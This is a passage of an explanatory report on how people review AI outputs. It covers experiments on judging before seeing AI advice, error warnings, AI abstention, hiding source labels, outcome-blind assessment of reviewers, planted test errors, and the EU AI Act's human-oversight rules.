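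The same doubt applies to labeling an algorithm as one that learns. In five experiments with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used algorithms more when they were given this label. This makes sense if people avoid algorithms because they expect them to repeat their mistakes. But the label describes future improvement, and a reviewer has to judge the current output.

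### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may stay too close to it. Asking for her own judgment first should prevent this. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 86 people who decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Participants judged some pairs without help and others with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. For the rest, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, in which case they could change their answer.

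Both kinds of help made people more accurate than no help. The table shows the mistakes per 100 pairs with each kind.

| | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted a wrong answer they had seen | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9 |
| All mistakes | 7.7 | 6.8 |

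The difference in total mistakes could be due to chance. When participants judged first, they accepted fewer of the wrong AI answers they saw, so overreliance fell by the usual measure. But they ended up agreeing with more of the AI's errors overall. The AI was wrong on 7.5 of every 100 pairs, and participants agreed with 38 percent of these errors when they judged first, compared with 28 percent when they saw its answer from the start.

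This happens because reviewers take a second look only when they disagree with the AI, and there are only two possible answers. If the AI is wrong, a reviewer who disagrees is already right, so a second look can't help and might lead her to switch to the wrong answer. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI never gets a second look. If the AI is right, a reviewer who disagrees is wrong, so a second look can only help. The procedure therefore suits an AI that is nearly always right, but it is a poor way to catch the AI's remaining mistakes, especially those that people also tend to make.

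Letting people decide when to see the AI's answer didn't help overall either. In one experiment, 80 participants asked for it on 27 percent of the pairs. They avoided some wrong advice by not asking, but they also missed correct advice. When they did ask, they tended to follow the AI's answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping the AI's answer from reviewers. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this method using over 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

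The extra accuracy again came from using more of the AI's right answers. The simulated procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the procedure would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 80 percent of the time after seeing its advice, while the second person in the simulation rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. Some cases are hard for everybody, so a second person often makes the same mistake as the AI.

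The method requires a second judgment in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. Real tiebreakers might also behave differently from simulated ones because they would know someone had already disagreed about the case.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is easy to add and should make people check more carefully. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on a task in which participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but the wrong answer for all ten samples with one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

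In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 percent were correct, and a third nothing about accuracy. The groups made mistakes on 13, 20 and 29 percent, respectively, of the samples the AI got wrong. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that mentioning errors works better than mentioning successes. The students told nothing later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate but made the most mistakes by following it, so knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't seem to be enough to catch its errors.

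The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The researchers also varied whether the AI's errors were false positives, which diagnosed healthy patients as ill, or false negatives, which missed the disease. They expected people to be more careful about missing a disease. The table shows how often participants were wrong about the samples the AI got wrong.

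| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, false positives | 15% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, false negatives | 19% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, both kinds together | 32% | 35% |

In the second experiment, the warning seemed to help more against false positives, but the difference between the two kinds of error could be chance (p = 0.11), and the third experiment did not support it. The warning's overall benefit shrank from about 12 points in the second experiment to 3 in the third. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. In the third experiment, people who never had an AI were wrong about only 4 percent of these samples, far less often than reviewers who had an AI and were warned.

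Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more of these mistakes after the switch-off than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned participants (15 percent) and unwarned participants (24 percent) was not significant, so the evidence for this benefit is suggestive at best.

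These experiments also couldn't measure the harm a warning might do. The task was so easy that people who rejected correct advice would usually have reached the right answer on their own. On a hard task, a warning might make them reject correct advice they needed. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Letting the AI give no advice

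An AI that gives advice only in some cases could spare reviewers bad advice and the effort of considering it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to such a system. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the middle four decisions, while the other group always received advice. The researchers then measured how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

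| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect differed significantly between confident and less confident participants, though the drop among less confident people could be due to chance. The selective AI mainly kept confident participants from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, confident participants who always received advice accepted it 57 percent of the time in the early decisions and 41 percent later. Those with the selective AI accepted it 61 percent of the time early on and 67 percent later.

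Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because confident people reported less effort when they had less advice to weigh against their own opinion. But they estimate that effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. Another possible explanation is that people may have found the other AI tiresome, because where the selective AI gave no advice, it recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. However, the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement became less willing to accept advice.

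The AI in this experiment never gave wrong advice, so the results can't show whether people would catch its errors. It also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would probably do so when it was uncertain. The wrong advice that a real system still gave would be advice it was confident in, and reviewers who knew that it advised only when confident might check it less. A useful follow-up would include some confident wrong advice and count how much of it people accepted.

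Withholding advice would mostly hurt people who need help. A new teacher who is unsure how to mark an essay gains nothing from being told that no advice is available, unless the system also sends the essay to someone more experienced.

### Hiding the AI label

If reviewers treat an output differently because an AI produced it, the simplest remedy would be to hide its source. For example, a school could send teachers marks from colleagues and from an AI in the same format, with no names. The teachers wouldn't know which marks came from the AI, so they couldn't correct a harsh mark less for that reason. They might still correct it too little, as the Greek teachers did even with a colleague's mark.

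Reviewers who can't see whether a person or an AI did the work would also lose useful information, because people and machines fail in different ways. Suppose a flood agency reviews 1,000 forecasts, half from an AI and half from meteorologists, and each half contains 50 errors. Faulty gauges cause 40 of the AI's errors, and arithmetic slips cause 40 of the meteorologists'. For each forecast, the reviewer has time either to test the gauge or to redo the arithmetic. If the forecasts are labeled by source, she can test the gauge for the AI's and redo the arithmetic for the meteorologists', and she finds 80 errors. If they are unlabeled and she always tests the gauge, she finds the AI's 40 gauge errors but misses the meteorologists' 40 arithmetic errors.

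If she finds a fault in the AI, she also needs the label to identify the other forecasts from the same software and check them.

A compromise would be to hide the source label until the reviewer has recorded her judgment, then reveal it with a list of that source's usual faults. The label couldn't affect her first judgment, but she could still use it in her final check. A school could test this by showing the label to some teachers at the start, to some after their first mark and to others never. Blinding might fail, because a reviewer can often guess the source from the style, especially if the output includes an explanation. Berger and colleagues' proposed procedure avoids this problem because the first reviewer never sees the AI's answer.

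Hiding the source may also conflict with the law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. Reviewers can't easily do this if they don't know they are reviewing an AI. Separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content to the public don't obviously apply to a mark or forecast that only a reviewer sees, but a student who receives the mark may reasonably want to know where it came from.

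### Judging reviewers by the evidence they had

None of these remedies helps a reviewer who knows that the AI is probably wrong but approves its output to protect herself from blame. Her employer could help by judging her decisions by what she could have known at the time. She would then have less reason to fear an override that turns out badly, and her override threshold should move back towards the level the harms alone would justify.

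Keeping the outcome from the people who assess a decision is better than telling managers to ignore it, because people can show outcome bias even when they agree that outcomes shouldn't count. Before anyone knew the result, the reviewer would record her reasons and her estimate of the chance that the AI was wrong. Later, a colleague would assess a sample of these records without learning what happened. The sample should include both approvals and overrides, and decisions that turned out well and badly, because a colleague who received records only after disasters could infer the outcome.

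Reviewers should also have to give written reasons for approvals and overrides. If only overrides require them, the paperwork further discourages reviewers from disagreeing with the AI.

Results still matter over many decisions. A reviewer who approves 100 warnings that she thinks are each 70 percent likely to be right should expect about 30 false alarms, and nobody should blame her for any one of them. If there are 60, either her estimates are poor or something has changed, and her employer should find out which. Outcomes can also reveal facts that she knew but left out of her record.

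The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Experiments show that outcomes distort how people judge decisions, and there is some evidence that expected blame changes what reviewers do. Neither finding shows that a fairer assessment would change reviewers' decisions. An employer's policy also can't control how a jury or a newspaper assigns blame, so a radiologist who still expects to lose in court may not be much reassured by her hospital's approval.

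### Planting known errors

An organisation can't tell whether any remedy works unless it knows which errors its reviewers miss. It usually doesn't know this in ordinary work, because an uncaught error looks the same as a right answer. It can find out by mixing test outputs, for which it already knows the right answers, with the real ones.

Kokje and colleagues planted a similar error to check that participants were paying attention. Each block of faces included a man and a woman whom the AI had supposedly matched. Anyone looking should have caught this, so it tests attention rather than judgment. Planted errors need to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most typing errors but missed most errors that required understanding the accounting rules, so a company that planted only typing errors would overestimate its reviewers.

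The planted errors should also include both harsh and lenient marks. A school that planted only lenient marks would not have discovered that teachers correct an AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's. It should plant some correct marks too, because a teacher who changes every mark will catch every error. To measure the effect of the label, the school could attribute a random half of the planted marks to a colleague and the rest to the AI. It should tell teachers in advance that some labels will be false.

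Measuring how often a teacher misses harsh errors to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted harsh marks, and measuring how often she misses lenient errors takes another 100. If she reviews 50 marks a day and two of them are planted errors, she needs 100 working days to review them all. Twenty teachers could review the same number of planted errors in a week, but the result would describe the group rather than any one teacher.

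Planting errors may also make teachers check more carefully than they normally would. If the AI gets 2 marks in 100 wrong and the school plants 4 more errors, teachers see about three times as many errors as usual. The extra care could be welcome, but it means the test may underestimate how many errors reviewers normally miss. The school also has to make sure that no planted mark ends up on a real student's record.

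### What European law asks of human overseers

According to Vicente and Matute's summary, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person responsible for oversight can understand their strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and override or reverse it. The design must also help that person stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

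These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education, employment and law enforcement. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. Software that marks schoolwork in Greece would probably fall under the earlier date, and AI built into a medical device under the later one.

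Vicente and Matute point out that the law doesn't say what standard adequate supervision has to meet. A developer might therefore try to satisfy the duty about overreliance with an on-screen warning, although in their third experiment a warning hardly reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed. The duty also doesn't address the opposite mistake, relying on the AI too little. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues already gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and reminding them not to rely on it too much could make them ignore it even when it was right.
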